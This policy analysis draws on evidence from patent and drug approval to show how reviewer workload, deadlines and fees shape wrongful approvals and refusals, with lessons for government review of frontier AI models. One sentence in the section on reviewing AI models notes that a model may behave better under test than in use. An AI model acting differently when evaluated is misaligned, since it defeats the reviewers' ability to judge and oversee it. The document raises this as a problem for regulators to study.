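# Reviewer workload and decision quality in the approval of AI models: evidence from patent and drug review

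## What approval review is and how it can go wrong

In an approval review, a government office checks whether something meets a legal standard before approving it. Patent offices review inventions, and drug regulators review medicines. Governments have begun to review powerful AI models before release, and several bills would let them block a release. Because AI review is so new, there is little evidence on how its decisions change when reviewers have more work than time. But patent and drug offices have worked under backlogs, quotas and deadlines for decades, and economists and political scientists have measured how those pressures affect decisions.

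The strictest kind of regime is called approval regulation. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define it as a combination of testing and veto, in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual model for such proposals. A duty to test and report is not enough to count as approval regulation. For example, a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, made developers of some large AI models send test results to the government, but they didn't need permission to release their models. A firm that needs approval tests more than it would by choice, and in the way the regulator prefers. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of such a regime comes from the tests rather than the decision. Reviewers' hours cost little compared with a clinical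 trial, yet they often run short.

Patent review fits the definition only loosely. An inventor does not have to test anything, and a refusal denies the inventor the right to stop others from using the invention but does not keep it off the market. In both patent and drug review, however, a reviewer with limited hours reads a file from an applicant who wants approval.

That reviewer can make two kinds of mistake: wrongful approval of something that fails the legal or safety standard, and wrongful refusal of something that meets it. Delay counts as wrongful refusal too, since a good drug that arrives two years late does nothing for the patients who needed it during those years.

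Applicants usually notice a wrongful refusal at once, because they receive the decision, know their product better than the reviewer does, and have money at stake. A slow decision also harms them. Kappos (2026), a former director of the US patent office, told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* that during every extra month of waiting, an applicant cannot enforce a right, license a technology or raise capital against it.

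The complaints that reach an approval office ordinarily come from applicants, because people harmed by a wrongful approval often do not know what harmed them or do not contest it. A bad patent imposes costs on competitors, who may pay for a licence rather than fight, and on their customers, who never hear of the patent. A drug's rare side effect looks like ordinary illness until someone counts enough cases. A bad approval can still become a scandal once it comes to light, as thalidomide did around 1960. Delay also harms people who do not complain, since most patients who would benefit from a drug stuck in review do not know it exists.

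### A patent application

An application to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) consists mainly of a description of the invention and a set of claims, the sentences that define what the patent owner may stop others from doing. Staff check the paperwork, a contractor sorts the application by technology, and it joins the backlog of submissions waiting for review. The backlog was 776,995 applications on April 6, 2026 (USPTO, 2026). According to Kappos, the average wait for a first answer was 20.8 months in fiscal 2026 through July.

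*Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes the examiner's job in detail. The examiner checks that the invention is of a kind the law allows patents on, that it is new, that it is not an obvious step from what already existed, and that the application describes it clearly. Checking newness and obviousness takes the most work, because the examiner has to search earlier patents and scientific papers, which lawyers call prior art. The search can take about half of the available time.

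The examiner then sends the applicant the decision. After a rejection, the applicant can argue against it or rewrite the claims, and the examiner reviews the application again and issues a "final" decision. If that is also a rejection, the applicant can still appeal to the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board or pay for another round of review through a request for continued examination. These requests have risen sharply, according to Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*, partly because the office has been working down its backlog of new applications. An examiner who rejects an application may therefore have to review it again, whereas granting it ends the examination.

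Patent law also favors approval. As the law professors Frakes and Wasserman explain, it presumes that an application complies when it arrives, so the examiner has to make the case against it. The default outcome of a review is what happens if time runs out before the reviewer has made that case. At the patent office, the default is a grant. An examiner who searches for nine hours and finds nothing has little ground for refusal, even if they would have found the decisive paper in a tenth hour.

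GAO reports that USPTO had 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal 2024, and that in that year it received about 527,000 new applications and granted about 365,000 patents. That is about 59 new applications per examiner. The office's director, Squires (2026), gave a count of 475,233 new applications for fiscal 2025 and described it as a rise of 2%, so Squires and GAO were evidently counting different things. Repeat filings add substantially to the workload. For fiscal 2027 the office expects 630,000 applications of the main types, of which 494,000 are original filings, according to USPTO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026).

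A patent examiner has about 19 hours per application in Frakes and Wasserman's older estimate, and about 20 in GAO's. The time varies by technology, so the same examiner might get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for satellite communication. Reviewer workload means the work an office assigns to a reviewer relative to the hours available for it. It can rise without more applications if the applications get harder or the prior art grows.

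### A drug application

A drug company does most of its work before the FDA begins reviewing its new drug application. It tests a molecule on animals and then, with the agency's clearance, on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and phases II and III examine safety and effectiveness in patients. Carpenter and Ezell write that the FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though with less precision. The company then submits the application, a massive file that includes the trial results, the manufacturing data and much else, and this starts the review clock. After its review, the FDA either approves the drug or sends the company a list of what is lacking.

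A company cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it. The default outcome is therefore the reverse of the patent office's, because a drug that nobody reviews stays off the market. Without other pressure, an overloaded drug regulator would probably decide late. A review deadline, a date by which the reviewer must decide or is expected to, changes this because the reviewer can no longer deal with doubt by waiting.

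Evidence keeps coming in after approval. Trials are usually too small to reveal rare harms, so the FDA collects reports of adverse events, and it can require further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. These trials are often late. Moore and Furberg, whom Carpenter and Ezell cite, found that for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 study commitments five years later.

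### Fees and review clocks

Both offices depend on fees from the applicants whose submissions they judge, though the FDA also gets money from taxpayers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on review, and in return the FDA has to meet targets for speed. At first it had to act on 90% of drug candidates within 12 months or face funding cuts, according to *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals*, a 2008 Harvard Gazette account of research by Carpenter and two colleagues. A 1997 law shortened the limit to 10 months.

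To "act" here means to decide, so a refusal meets the deadline just as an approval does, and on paper the law favours neither. But the deadlines come up for renewal every five years, which gives the FDA a standing reason to protect its record of punctuality. The effects of the 1992 law are also hard to measure because it introduced deadlines and money for reviewers at the same time, and these could easily push the quality of decisions in opposite directions.

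The USPTO depends entirely on fees. For fiscal 2027, it expects $4.47 billion in patent fees and asks Congress for a net appropriation of zero. When fees fall, the office loses reviewers. Kappos recalled that it froze hiring in the 2009 downturn, and that by May 2010 it had lost 127 examiners that fiscal year and replaced nine. Applications kept arriving during this time. The office has since built up a reserve to cover drops in fee income.

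The law caps the office's total fees at its estimated total costs but gives it some discretion over individual fees, according to USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). The office uses that discretion to keep upfront fees low. They cover only about half the cost of examination, and the office recovers the rest from fees that owners pay when a patent issues and later to keep it in force. Wasserman told a House hearing in September 2026 that this helps inventors enter the patent system but could create pressure to grant patents when revenue falls short, according to IPWatchdog's *Issa Hesitant to Renew USPTO Fee-Setting Authority Amid PTAB Changes* (2026). In Senate testimony, Wasserman had also urged Congress to restructure the fees to weaken that incentive. USPTO cites a study it commissioned, which concluded that the fee structure has no effect on examination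 and patenting decisions. Because the office is not neutral about its own incentives, resolving the dispute requires outside data.

### What reviewing an AI model involves

A reviewer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, uses capability tests to find out what the model can do, for instance whether it can help a novice build a weapon or break into a computer network. To check whether the developer's safeguards hold, testers play the attacker and try to get the model to do what its developer meant to prevent, a practice known as red teaming. The reviewer also reads the developer's own test results and its argument that release is safe. Carpenter and Ezell see weak points in all of this. Red teamers look mostly for harms that someone has already imagined. A model may behave better under test than in use, the developer may show the regulator only some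 of its tests, and other people may modify the model afterwards. Drug reviewers are better placed, since they have known for decades to check for liver damage and have good statistics for doing it.

### How researchers tell a wrong decision from a right one

Nobody keeps a register of wrongful approvals. The USPTO grades samples of its own decisions, though the GAO doubts parts of that grading. Researchers therefore rely mostly on proxies, which are later events that should be more common after bad decisions than after good ones.

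For patents, the obvious proxy for wrongful approval is invalidation. Allison, Lemley and Schwartz (2015), whom GAO cites, found that about 40% of patents challenged in federal court turn out to be invalid. At the appeal board, about a third of the patents in trials that ended in fiscal 2023 lost some or all of their claims. Neither figure is an error rate for the office. Fewer than 1% of patents are ever challenged at the board, and USPTO notes that accused infringers often take a licence on a strong patent and fight a weak one. This selection makes patents in general look worse than they are. However, the figures also leave out wrongful patents that nobody thinks worth fighting. Courts may also have changed the legal standard since the grant, in which case the examiner made no mistake.

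Challengers can also spend far more on searching than an examiner can. A USPTO study that GAO describes found that in most cases the examiner had not seen the prior art that the challenger brought to the board. For the study of workload, this is more a reason to use invalidation as a measure of the examiner's work than to discount it, because an examiner short of time would be expected to stop searching too early.

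A biased proxy can still be good enough for comparing groups. If patents from rushed and unrushed examiners are selected for litigation in the same way, a higher invalidation rate among the rushed group's patents suggests that rushed examiners wrongly grant more of them, even if both rates are far from the true error rates. The comparison fails when selection differs between the groups, for example if rushed examiners handle more valuable technologies, which companies litigate more often.

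Another proxy is disagreement between offices. Inventors often seek a patent on the same invention in several countries, so researchers can check whether European or Japanese examiners refused patents that the US office granted. This comparison covers many patents that are never litigated. But the offices apply different laws, notably to software, and applicants may narrow their claims in only one country. Some drop a foreign application because the market there is small. A mismatch therefore doesn't show which office was wrong.

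The most direct sign that a drug's approval was a mistake is its withdrawal from the market for safety reasons. Such withdrawals are rare, so there are few cases to analyze, and they have to be separated from cases where a company discontinued a drug because it didn't sell. New safety warnings, the most serious of which is the FDA's boxed warning, are more common but harder to interpret. A new warning may mean that the reviewer missed something in the file, or that later monitoring found a harm too rare for any trial to detect. A widely used drug will also generate more reports, and so perhaps more warnings, than an equally risky drug that few people take.

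All of these proxies detect wrongful approvals, but wrongful refusals leave much less evidence. A rejected patent applicant can appeal, but the USPTO expects only about 4,080 appeals in fiscal 2027, and applicants with little money at stake will seldom file one. A drug that the FDA wrongly turns down is given to almost no one outside its trials, so there is no record of how much it would have helped patients.

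## What theory predicts when reviewers run short of time

An office with more submissions than it can review properly can let applicants wait or spend less time on each submission. Shorter reviews let more mistakes through. The first question is whether those mistakes matter enough to pay for preventing them, and one well-known argument is that most mistakes at the patent office do not.

### When cheap review makes sense

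Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that the office was roughly right to review applications quickly. Rational ignorance is the economist's term for choosing not to find something out because the answer would cost more than it is worth. Lemley estimated that owners sue over at most about 2% of patents, and either sue over or earn royalties from only about 5%, but acknowledged having no hard data on licensing. Owners let nearly two-thirds of patents lapse early by not paying the fees that keep them in force. If the office reviewed every application carefully, it would spend most of that effort on patents that nobody will ever use against anyone.

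Lemley then estimated that the reform critics wanted, doubling the 18 hours that examiners spent on an average application, would add $1.52 billion a year to the cost of obtaining patents, in office fees and lawyers' bills. He assumed that the extra hours would stop 10% of patents, or about 15,000 a year, and would therefore save $262 million, 10% of what companies spent on patent lawsuits and licensing. The reform would thus cost about $100,000 for each patent it stopped, and each of those patents would have cost about $17,500 in lawsuits and licensing.

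The $262 million excludes payments by companies that license a bad patent because fighting it would cost more. Lemley put the avoidable part of these payments at $443 million at most, and adding that still leaves the savings below the cost. The result depends heavily on how many bad patents the extra hours would catch. Lemley thought 10% was generous. At about 22%, the savings would match the cost if they included those payments at Lemley's upper bound. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, used newer estimates and concluded that more examiner time would pay for itself.

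Lemley's argument also depends on a later check that works. For patents this is a court, where lawyers and experts may spend thousands of hours on a single patent and the accused company has a strong incentive to look for flaws. But in the cases Lemley cites, a final ruling on validity came an average of 8.6 years after the grant, and a court can rule only if somebody brings a case. Schankerman and Schuett (2020), in *Patent Screening, Innovation, and Welfare*, built a model in which courts never make a mistake and fitted it to US data. They count a patent as weak if the owner would have developed the invention without one. In their model, only 17% of weak patents are valuable enough for a competitor to consider a challenge, and in about two-thirds of those cases the owner prevents the challenge by offering cheap license terms. At least 94% of weak patents would therefore never reach court,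 even if courts made no mistakes.

The argument fails most clearly when one wrongful approval can do very large harm. Lemley's $17,500 is an average over many patents, and no single bad patent changes it much. Suppose instead that 9,999 out of 10,000 wrongful approvals do no harm and the last one causes a loss of $10 billion. The average loss is then $1 million per wrongful approval, so paying $100,000 to prevent one is worthwhile. Almost no approval matters in this example either, but it doesn't follow that review should be cheap.

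It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. A court can cancel a patent and the FDA can withdraw a drug, although withdrawal doesn't help a patient who has already died. Nobody can recall an AI model once people have copied its weights, the numbers that make it work. Lemley was open to a system like Japan's, in which the office examines an application only if the applicant asks, and the owner can't enforce a patent until the office has examined it. That would concentrate examiners' hours on the patents that matter. Examination can wait in such a system because a patent does no harm while it is unexamined, but a product that people are already using can do harm before anyone reviews it.

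### How missed defects grow as hours shrink

Suppose a submission contains one hidden defect, and a reviewer who has not found it yet has the same chance of finding it in the next hour, however long they have already looked. If finding it takes 10 hours on average, the chance of finding it within t hours is 1 − exp(−t/10). The term exp(−t/10) is the chance that the reviewer still has not found it, and it shrinks by the same proportion every hour.

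Suppose 20 of 100 submissions are defective, and the reviewer approves any submission in which they find no defect. With 20 hours per submission, the chance of missing a defect is exp(−2), or 13.5%, so the reviewer wrongly approves about 2.7 of the 20. With 10 hours, the chance rises to exp(−1), or 36.8%, and wrongful approvals nearly triple to about 7.4.

However, the overall approval rate rises only from about 83% to 87%, because most submissions were sound to begin with. An office that watched only its approval rate could easily attribute the increase to better applications.

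A modest cut in hours can also do more damage than it seems to, because the reviewer still has to read the file and write the decision. If a patent examiner spends 10 of 20 hours searching, losing five hours may halve the search time. In the model, misses would then rise from 7.4 to 12.1.

These numbers rest on the assumption that all defects are equally hard to find, which is surely wrong. Suppose instead that half of them take two hours to find on average and the other half take 50. A 20-hour search then misses 6.7 of the 20 defects, and a 10-hour search misses 8.3, because both searches find nearly all the easy defects and miss most of the hard ones. So theory predicts that less time means more misses, but the size of the effect depends on how hard the defects are to find and can be determined only from data.

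### Which mistake a shortage of time produces

The reviewer in the example above approved anything in which they found no defect. A patent examiner is in roughly the same position, because a grant is the default outcome. Lemley adds that examiners have to write up their reasons for a rejection but not for a grant.

For drugs, the default is refusal. Since 1962, US law has required companies to show that a drug works, as well as that it is safe, before they sell it (Carpenter, *Protection without Capture*, 2004). Suppose a reviewer needs 10 hours on average to confirm that a sound submission meets the standard, and can never confirm this for a defective one. The same curve then gives the number of sound submissions still unapproved when time runs out.

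| Hours per submission | Defective ones approved, of 20, if approval is the default | Sound ones not approved, of 80, if refusal is the default |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 48.5 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 10.8 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The reviewers in the two columns are equally skilled and rushed, so only the default outcome determines whether the public gets bad products or goes without good ones. In practice, a drug reviewer can also overlook a danger in a file that looks complete, and a patent examiner can also write a hasty rejection. But time pressure should still push errors in the direction the table shows.

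A legislature can change the default outcome of an unfinished review without changing the safety standard. If a product may go on sale whenever the regulator misses a deadline, lack of time will lead to wrongful approvals, even if the law requires the applicant to prove safety. Making rejection the default may help less than expected. Lemley considered requiring inventors to prove that they deserve a patent, but warned that this might simply make examinations longer, because applicants could keep coming back after a rejection.

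### Why waiting times can jump

If the office protects the length of each review, the shortage shows up as a backlog. Take a single reviewer who can finish c submissions a month on average, while a arrive. Submissions arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others. (Strictly, the review times follow an exponential distribution, so a half-finished review will still take as long, on average, as a fresh one.)

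Let N be the average number of submissions in the office and W the average time each one spends there, including the review itself. A new submission finds N others ahead of it. Each takes 1/c of a month, and so does the new one, so W = (N + 1)/c. The number in the office also equals the arrival rate times the length of stay, N = aW: if eight arrive every month and each stays half a month, there will be about four there at any time. Putting the two together gives cW = aW + 1, and so

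W = 1/(c − a).

The mean time in the system is one divided by the reviewer's spare capacity. With a capacity of 10 reviews a month and eight arrivals, the mean time is half a month. At 9.5 arrivals it is two months, and at 9.9 it is ten months, although an average review still takes about three days. At 10 arrivals or more, the backlog keeps growing. An office can therefore cope well for years while demand rises slowly, then fall far behind after a small further rise.

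The length of the delay depends on how much review times vary. If every review took the same time, the two-month delay at 9.5 arrivals would fall to about one month. Delays are also shorter when reviewers share one queue than when the same people work separately, because a long review holds up only one of them. In both cases, delays still rise steeply near full capacity. To avoid this, an office needs enough reviewers that some are occasionally idle, which is hard to justify in a budget hearing.

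Shortening the reviews is cheaper, at least at first. A reviewer who works 160 hours a month and spends 16 on each submission can review 10 a month. Cutting each review to 13 hours and 20 minutes raises that to 12. With 9.5 submissions arriving a month, the mean time from submission to decision falls from two months to about 12 days. In the search model, missed defects rise by about 30%. Applicants would notice the shorter wait within months, but the additional mistakes might take years to discover.

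### Deciding when to stop learning

In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter treats drug approval as an optimal stopping problem, in which evidence keeps arriving and the regulator has to choose when to act on it. The harm seen in trials up to time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where μ is the drug's true danger and σz(t) is random noise. The regulator sees only the sum and has to infer μ from it. More data make the estimate better, but each month adds less than the one before.

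Approval is hard to take back, and approving a dangerous drug damages the agency's reputation for protecting the public. So a rational regulator waits until the expected benefit of approval exceeds both the expected danger and the value of what it could still learn. Some delay is therefore sensible even for drugs that turn out to be fine. Companies the regulator knows well should get quicker approvals, since there is less left to learn about them. Carpenter shows that this can hold even for a company whose safety record is worse than average, without any favoritism by the regulator.

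Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, add a deadline to this kind of model as a bonus for deciding in time. As an invented example, suppose that approving a drug now is worth 5 to the regulator, studying it for another three months is worth 8, and meeting a 12-month deadline is worth an extra 4. In month six, the regulator can keep studying and still collect the bonus, so studying is worth 12 and approving is worth 9. In month 12, waiting means giving up the bonus, so approving is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8, and the regulator approves the drug on evidence it would have found insufficient six months earlier.

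The same thing happens to every drug about which the regulator has moderate doubts, so approvals pile up just before the deadline. After the deadline, the bonus is gone and the regulator is as cautious as before. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that once a drug has missed its date, it can no longer count toward the FDA's yearly target, so the agency has less reason to hurry. This helps explain Carpenter and Grimmer's odd prediction that a deadline can make decisions faster on average but less predictable.

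Mistakes should also grow faster than the pressure. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that doubling the penalty for lateness could make the error four times as large, or more. A mild penalty leads reviewers to rush only the cases that were nearly ready for approval. A heavier one leads them to also rush cases with weaker evidence, so there are more rushed approvals and each is more likely to be wrong. If the number of rushed approvals and the risk of error in each both doubled, there would be four times as many mistakes.

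According to Carpenter, the main penalty the FDA faces for missing a single deadline is criticism. That criticism comes at once, whereas any blame for a poor decision comes years later, if at all. An agency that cares about its reputation may therefore give too much weight to meeting deadlines.

In Carpenter and Grimmer's model, the regulator can approve a product or keep reviewing it, but cannot refuse it. A real FDA reviewer can, and Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that a refusal just before the deadline often sends the work back to the company at much less risk to the agency's reputation. Reviewers might therefore refuse doubtful drugs just before the deadline instead of approving them. The theory is fairly convincing on why decisions bunch before a deadline, but less so on why they should be approvals. Whether they are depends on how much pressure the regulator faces from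 companies and patients when it refuses.

Slow approvals are also not necessarily safe. McClellan found that longer testing goes together with more wrongful approvals, both in a model of approval rules and in data on FDA decisions. This can be true even if more time would improve the decision on any given drug, because difficult drugs may both take longer and be misjudged more often. Any estimate of the effect of time pressure has to account for this, since reviewers do not allocate their hours at random.

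### How weak review attracts weak applications

The discussion so far has treated the quality of applications as fixed, but inventors with weak inventions have more reason to apply when examiners are overloaded. *Patent Office in Innovation Policy* (Caillaud and Duchêne, 2009) models this feedback. In the model, examiners always recognize a good invention but fail to spot a weak one with probability h, which rises with the number of applications. If a patent is worth v and the application fee is f, the owner of a weak invention applies when h × v is at least f.

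Suppose that a patent is worth $100,000 and the application fee is $20,000. When only good inventions come in, examiners have time to review them carefully and would mistakenly approve only 10% of weak ones. A weak application would then bring in $10,000 on average, less than the fee, so weak applicants stay away and examiners continue to have time. But if everyone applies, suppose that examiners mistakenly approve 40% of weak applications. A weak application is then worth $40,000 on average, so everyone keeps applying and examiners stay overloaded. The office could end up in either situation with the same fee, law and staff.

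The overloaded office also reduces the reward for research. When companies apply only with good inventions, turning a weak idea into a good one gains a company $80,000, the value of the patent less the fee. When companies apply with weak ideas too, a weak idea already has a 40% chance of a patent, so improving it gains the company only $60,000. Caillaud and Duchêne conclude that companies then do less research and file more applications.

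Small improvements might not get an office out of this. In the example, it would have to cut its miss rate under a full load from 40% to below 20% before weak applicants gave up. Raising the fee above $40,000 would also work, but good inventors would pay it too and do less research. Caillaud and Duchêne prefer a penalty for rejected applications. A weak application has a 60% chance of being rejected, so a $40,000 penalty would lower its expected value from $40,000 to $16,000, which is less than the fee. Good inventors would never pay the penalty, because in the model examiners never reject a good invention. Real examiners sometimes do, and a small company with a sound but unusual invention might not risk applying.

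The feedback is probably much weaker for drugs, since few companies would pay for trials of a drug they expect to fail just because reviewers are busy. The patent office has to rely more on its fee to keep weak applications out.

Schankerman and Schuett study how to set that fee. Applicants with weak inventions are less likely to pass examination, so a fee due only after the grant deters them less than one due at the start. Fees should therefore come early, which is the opposite of what the US office does. But the effect in their simulations is small unless the office spends the additional money on examination. They estimate that social welfare would rise by 0.8% if the office did so and caught 55% of weak applications instead of 48%. In the best version of their system, the office would catch 82% and charge about five times as much. Welfare would be 3% higher, even though 7% of the innovation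 that depends on patents would disappear.

In their model, better examination helps partly because weak applicants stop applying, a benefit that does not show up in counts of rejections. But if examination deterred every weak applicant, the office would have none left to catch and no reason to keep examining carefully. *Inventors and Impostors* finds that this problem matters little when examiners work with hard evidence, such as an earlier publication that anyone can check. The problem is more serious when they rely on judgment, because the outcome then depends heavily on how much the examiners themselves care about getting the answer right.

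An office's goals also affect how well it examines applications. *Patent Office Governance and Patent System Quality* (Picard and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, 2011) compares offices with different aims. It finds that a self-funded office that tries to attract as many applications as possible will examine less well than one that tries to maximize social welfare or, more surprisingly, one that maximizes its own profit. So paying for review out of fees need not lower its quality, but treating the number of applicants as a measure of success probably does.

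Schankerman and Schuett estimate that nearly half of US patents go to inventions that did not need one. In *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, Matcham and Schankerman estimate a different model from detailed records of examiners' decisions. They find screening moderately effective and attribute much of this to the examiners' own motivation. The two results are compatible because Matcham and Schankerman judge examiners by the existing legal standard, which does not depend on whether an inventor would have gone ahead without a patent. An examiner can therefore apply the law correctly and still grant a patent that society would be better off without.

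## Natural experiments at the US patent office: examiner time and fees

In theory, an examiner short of time should wrongly grant more patents, but how many more depends on how hard the defects are to find. Researchers can compare the same examiner with more time and with less, because the patent office cuts the hours an examiner gets for each application whenever it promotes them. This is better than comparing busy examiners with less busy ones, who may also differ in temperament or in the applications they handle. Economists call a study that uses a change like this cut in hours, which was not made for research, a natural experiment.

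### Promotions that cut the time per application

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed patent examiners as they were promoted. Examiners join at various grades of the federal pay scale and can rise to GS-14, above which the work is largely supervisory. Each promotion shortens the expected time per application by roughly 10 to 15%, so a GS-14 examiner gets about half as long as a GS-7 examiner for the same application. One promotion happens within GS-13, when an examiner gains the right to sign some decisions without a senior colleague's approval.

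Frakes and Wasserman collected about 1.4 million applications from March 2001 onwards that the office had granted or the applicant had abandoned by July 2012. About 9,000 examiners had handled them, and freedom-of-information requests produced staff lists with each examiner's grade. They then estimated an equation that, in simplified form, looks like this:

grant = examiner + year + grade + experience + chance

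"Grant" is 1 if the application became a patent and 0 otherwise. The examiner term gives each person a separate baseline, so leniency that is constant throughout an examiner's career does not affect the result. The year term accounts for anything that changed across the whole office. The grade term is the one that matters here. It measures how much more often the same examiner grants at, say, GS-12 than at GS-7.

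The table shows the hours in one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex. The last two columns show the percentage-point rise in the grant rate relative to GS-7, across all fields.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise after allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
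| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, signs some decisions | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Halving an examiner's time is associated with a 15 to 28% rise in the number of patents they grant, calculated from the overall grant rate of 68%.

The two estimates differ because examiners gain experience as they are promoted, which makes the effects of promotion and experience hard to separate. An examiner's experience is the current year minus the year they started, so an equation with a baseline for every examiner and every year cannot also estimate a separate effect for each year of experience. Frakes and Wasserman therefore grouped experience into two-year blocks, which assumes that an examiner with two years' experience behaves like one with three. The lower estimate depends on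 that assumption, but it is still the safer of the two. It also matches the rise of about 10 points in the grant rate of examiners they could follow all the way from GS-7 to GS-14.

The rise is also smaller if an examiner's grade is measured at the first decision on an application instead of the last. The general pattern holds in nearly all of the 37 technology fields studied. In a few, including drugs, the grant rate fell after the first promotion and then rose, but most examiners in those fields start at GS-11 or GS-12, so there is little data on early promotions.

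With less time, examiners cut back on obviousness rejections, which take the most work. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier publications that each cover part of it, and argue that a skilled person would have combined them. Rejecting it as not new takes only one publication that covers all of it. On average, obviousness made up 45% of the types of rejection an application received. That share fell by 5 percentage points between grades GS-7 and GS-14, and controlling for experience hardly changed the result. The records show whether an application received an obviousness rejection, but not how many claims the rejection covered or how easily the applicant overcame it.

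The evidence on searching is weaker. Frakes and Wasserman measured the share of prior art listed on each patent that came from the examiner instead of the applicant. This share averaged 55% and fell by 5 percentage points as examiners rose to GS-14, but by only 2 points after controlling for experience. The share can also fall because applicants list more prior art, and it is available only for applications that became patents.

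### Whether the extra patents were mistakes

Senior examiners' higher grant rate could mean that they make more mistakes, or that they approve sound inventions they would have wrongly refused as juniors. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman used about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices. Those offices have broadly similar standards and spend considerably more on each application, so their decisions give some indication of what a US examiner would have decided with more time.

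Of these inventions, 44% were accepted by both the European and Japanese offices. That rate was 7 points lower for patents an examiner granted at GS-14 than for those the same examiner granted at GS-7, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The rate also fell at each office separately, by 6 points in Europe and 5 in Japan. When an examiner grants more patents and their average quality falls, the additional patents must be worse than average.

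A rough calculation shows how much worse the extra patents are. Suppose an examiner at GS-7 grants 60 of 100 applications, and both foreign offices accept half of those inventions, or 30. At GS-14 the same examiner grants 70, and both foreign offices accept 43% of them, which is again about 30. Both offices would therefore have accepted almost none of the 10 extra patents. These round numbers are close to what Frakes and Wasserman's lower estimate implies. With their higher estimate, both offices would have accepted about a quarter of the extra patents, which is half the usual rate. Both calculations assume that promotions have the same effect on inventions with foreign applications as on all others.

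Foreign decisions are a poor guide to the quality of any single US patent, because laws differ and applicants drop some applications for business reasons. But neither problem has much to do with whether the US examiner has just been promoted, so both should largely cancel out in a comparison of the same examiner's earlier and later decisions. It remains uncertain whether the extra patents were bad enough to be invalid. Frakes and Wasserman claim only that they were more questionable than the typical patent.

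Other measures gave similar results. In a 2014 version of the paper, Frakes and Wasserman found that owners were generally less likely to renew patents from examiners with less time, and that later patents were less likely to cite them. Renewals and citations measure a patent's value more than its validity, so the foreign comparison was an improvement. They also found that patents from GS-14 examiners ended up in court about 63% more often than patents from GS-7 examiners. That estimate does not compare each examiner with their own earlier work, because the calculation would have been too large. Companies also sue over valuable patents as well as dubious ones, so the estimate is better evidence that these patents lead to legal expenses than that they are invalid.

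Applicants are no more likely to appeal against rejections by time-pressed examiners, according to a review of Frakes and Wasserman's later work published on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research. If time pressure simply made examiners careless, wrongful refusals should rise, and appeals with them. The finding therefore fits the idea that a shortage of time pushes decisions toward a grant, the default outcome, though it is weak evidence because appeals are rare. In another study described in the review, Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners close to a deadline often write rushed, poor rejections. The applicant can answer such a rejection and still get the patent, so its main effect is another round of review.

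### Experience, promotion and supervision

Before the promotion study, the best evidence on senior examiners came from Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*. They looked at 10,000 applications from January 2001 and found that more experienced examiners granted more patents and cited less prior art. A discussant of Frakes and Wasserman's paper, writing on the patent blog Written Description (2014), suggested this might be because senior examiners are out of touch with current science, are too close to pro-patent interests, or have less time.

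Lemley and Sampat could not tell these explanations apart, because they had no data on grades and saw each examiner at only one point in time. Frakes and Wasserman could, and in their data the grant rate of examiners with at least 14 years' experience was 33.5 percentage points higher than that of examiners in their first two years. The gap fell to 10.7 points after they allowed for when each examiner had joined and how long each stayed in total. Allowing for grade as well reduced it to 3.3 points, and comparing examiners only with their own past removed it. Most of the original gap was therefore a difference between generations, since examiners who joined in the early 1990s granted patents more often than later recruits throughout their careers. Promotions account for a smaller part of it.

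With experience alone, an examiner's grant rate rises by 7 or 8 percentage points in the first few years, stays there for a while and then falls back, which is not what Lemley and Sampat's result would suggest. Within a single grade, the rate eventually declines, then jumps at the next promotion. By the ninth year at GS-14, for example, it is more than 5 points below where it was on arrival. Obviousness rejections become more common within a grade and drop at each promotion. It looks as though examiners slowly get better at building a case against an application, then lose some of the time they need to do it when they are promoted.

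This pattern is the best reason to believe the time explanation. If age or higher pay made examiners more lenient, their grant rates would keep rising between promotions, as they grew older and got the routine raises that come with years in a grade.

The pattern also makes it unlikely that the office was promoting examiners because they had begun to grant more. Frakes and Wasserman looked at examiners with at least four years of records on each side of their promotion to GS-14. Their grant rates fell slightly before promotion, rose by 1.8 points on promotion and showed no clear change afterwards. The fastest-rising examiners, who took three years or fewer to get from GS-12 to GS-14, also had grant rates 12 points lower than those who took eight or more, although most of that gap disappears after allowing for grade and other differences.

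Most examiners spend no more than a year at each of the lowest grades, so it is hard to tell from the data whether grade or experience changed their behavior there. The estimates for those grades come from the few examiners who stayed longer, who may not be typical.

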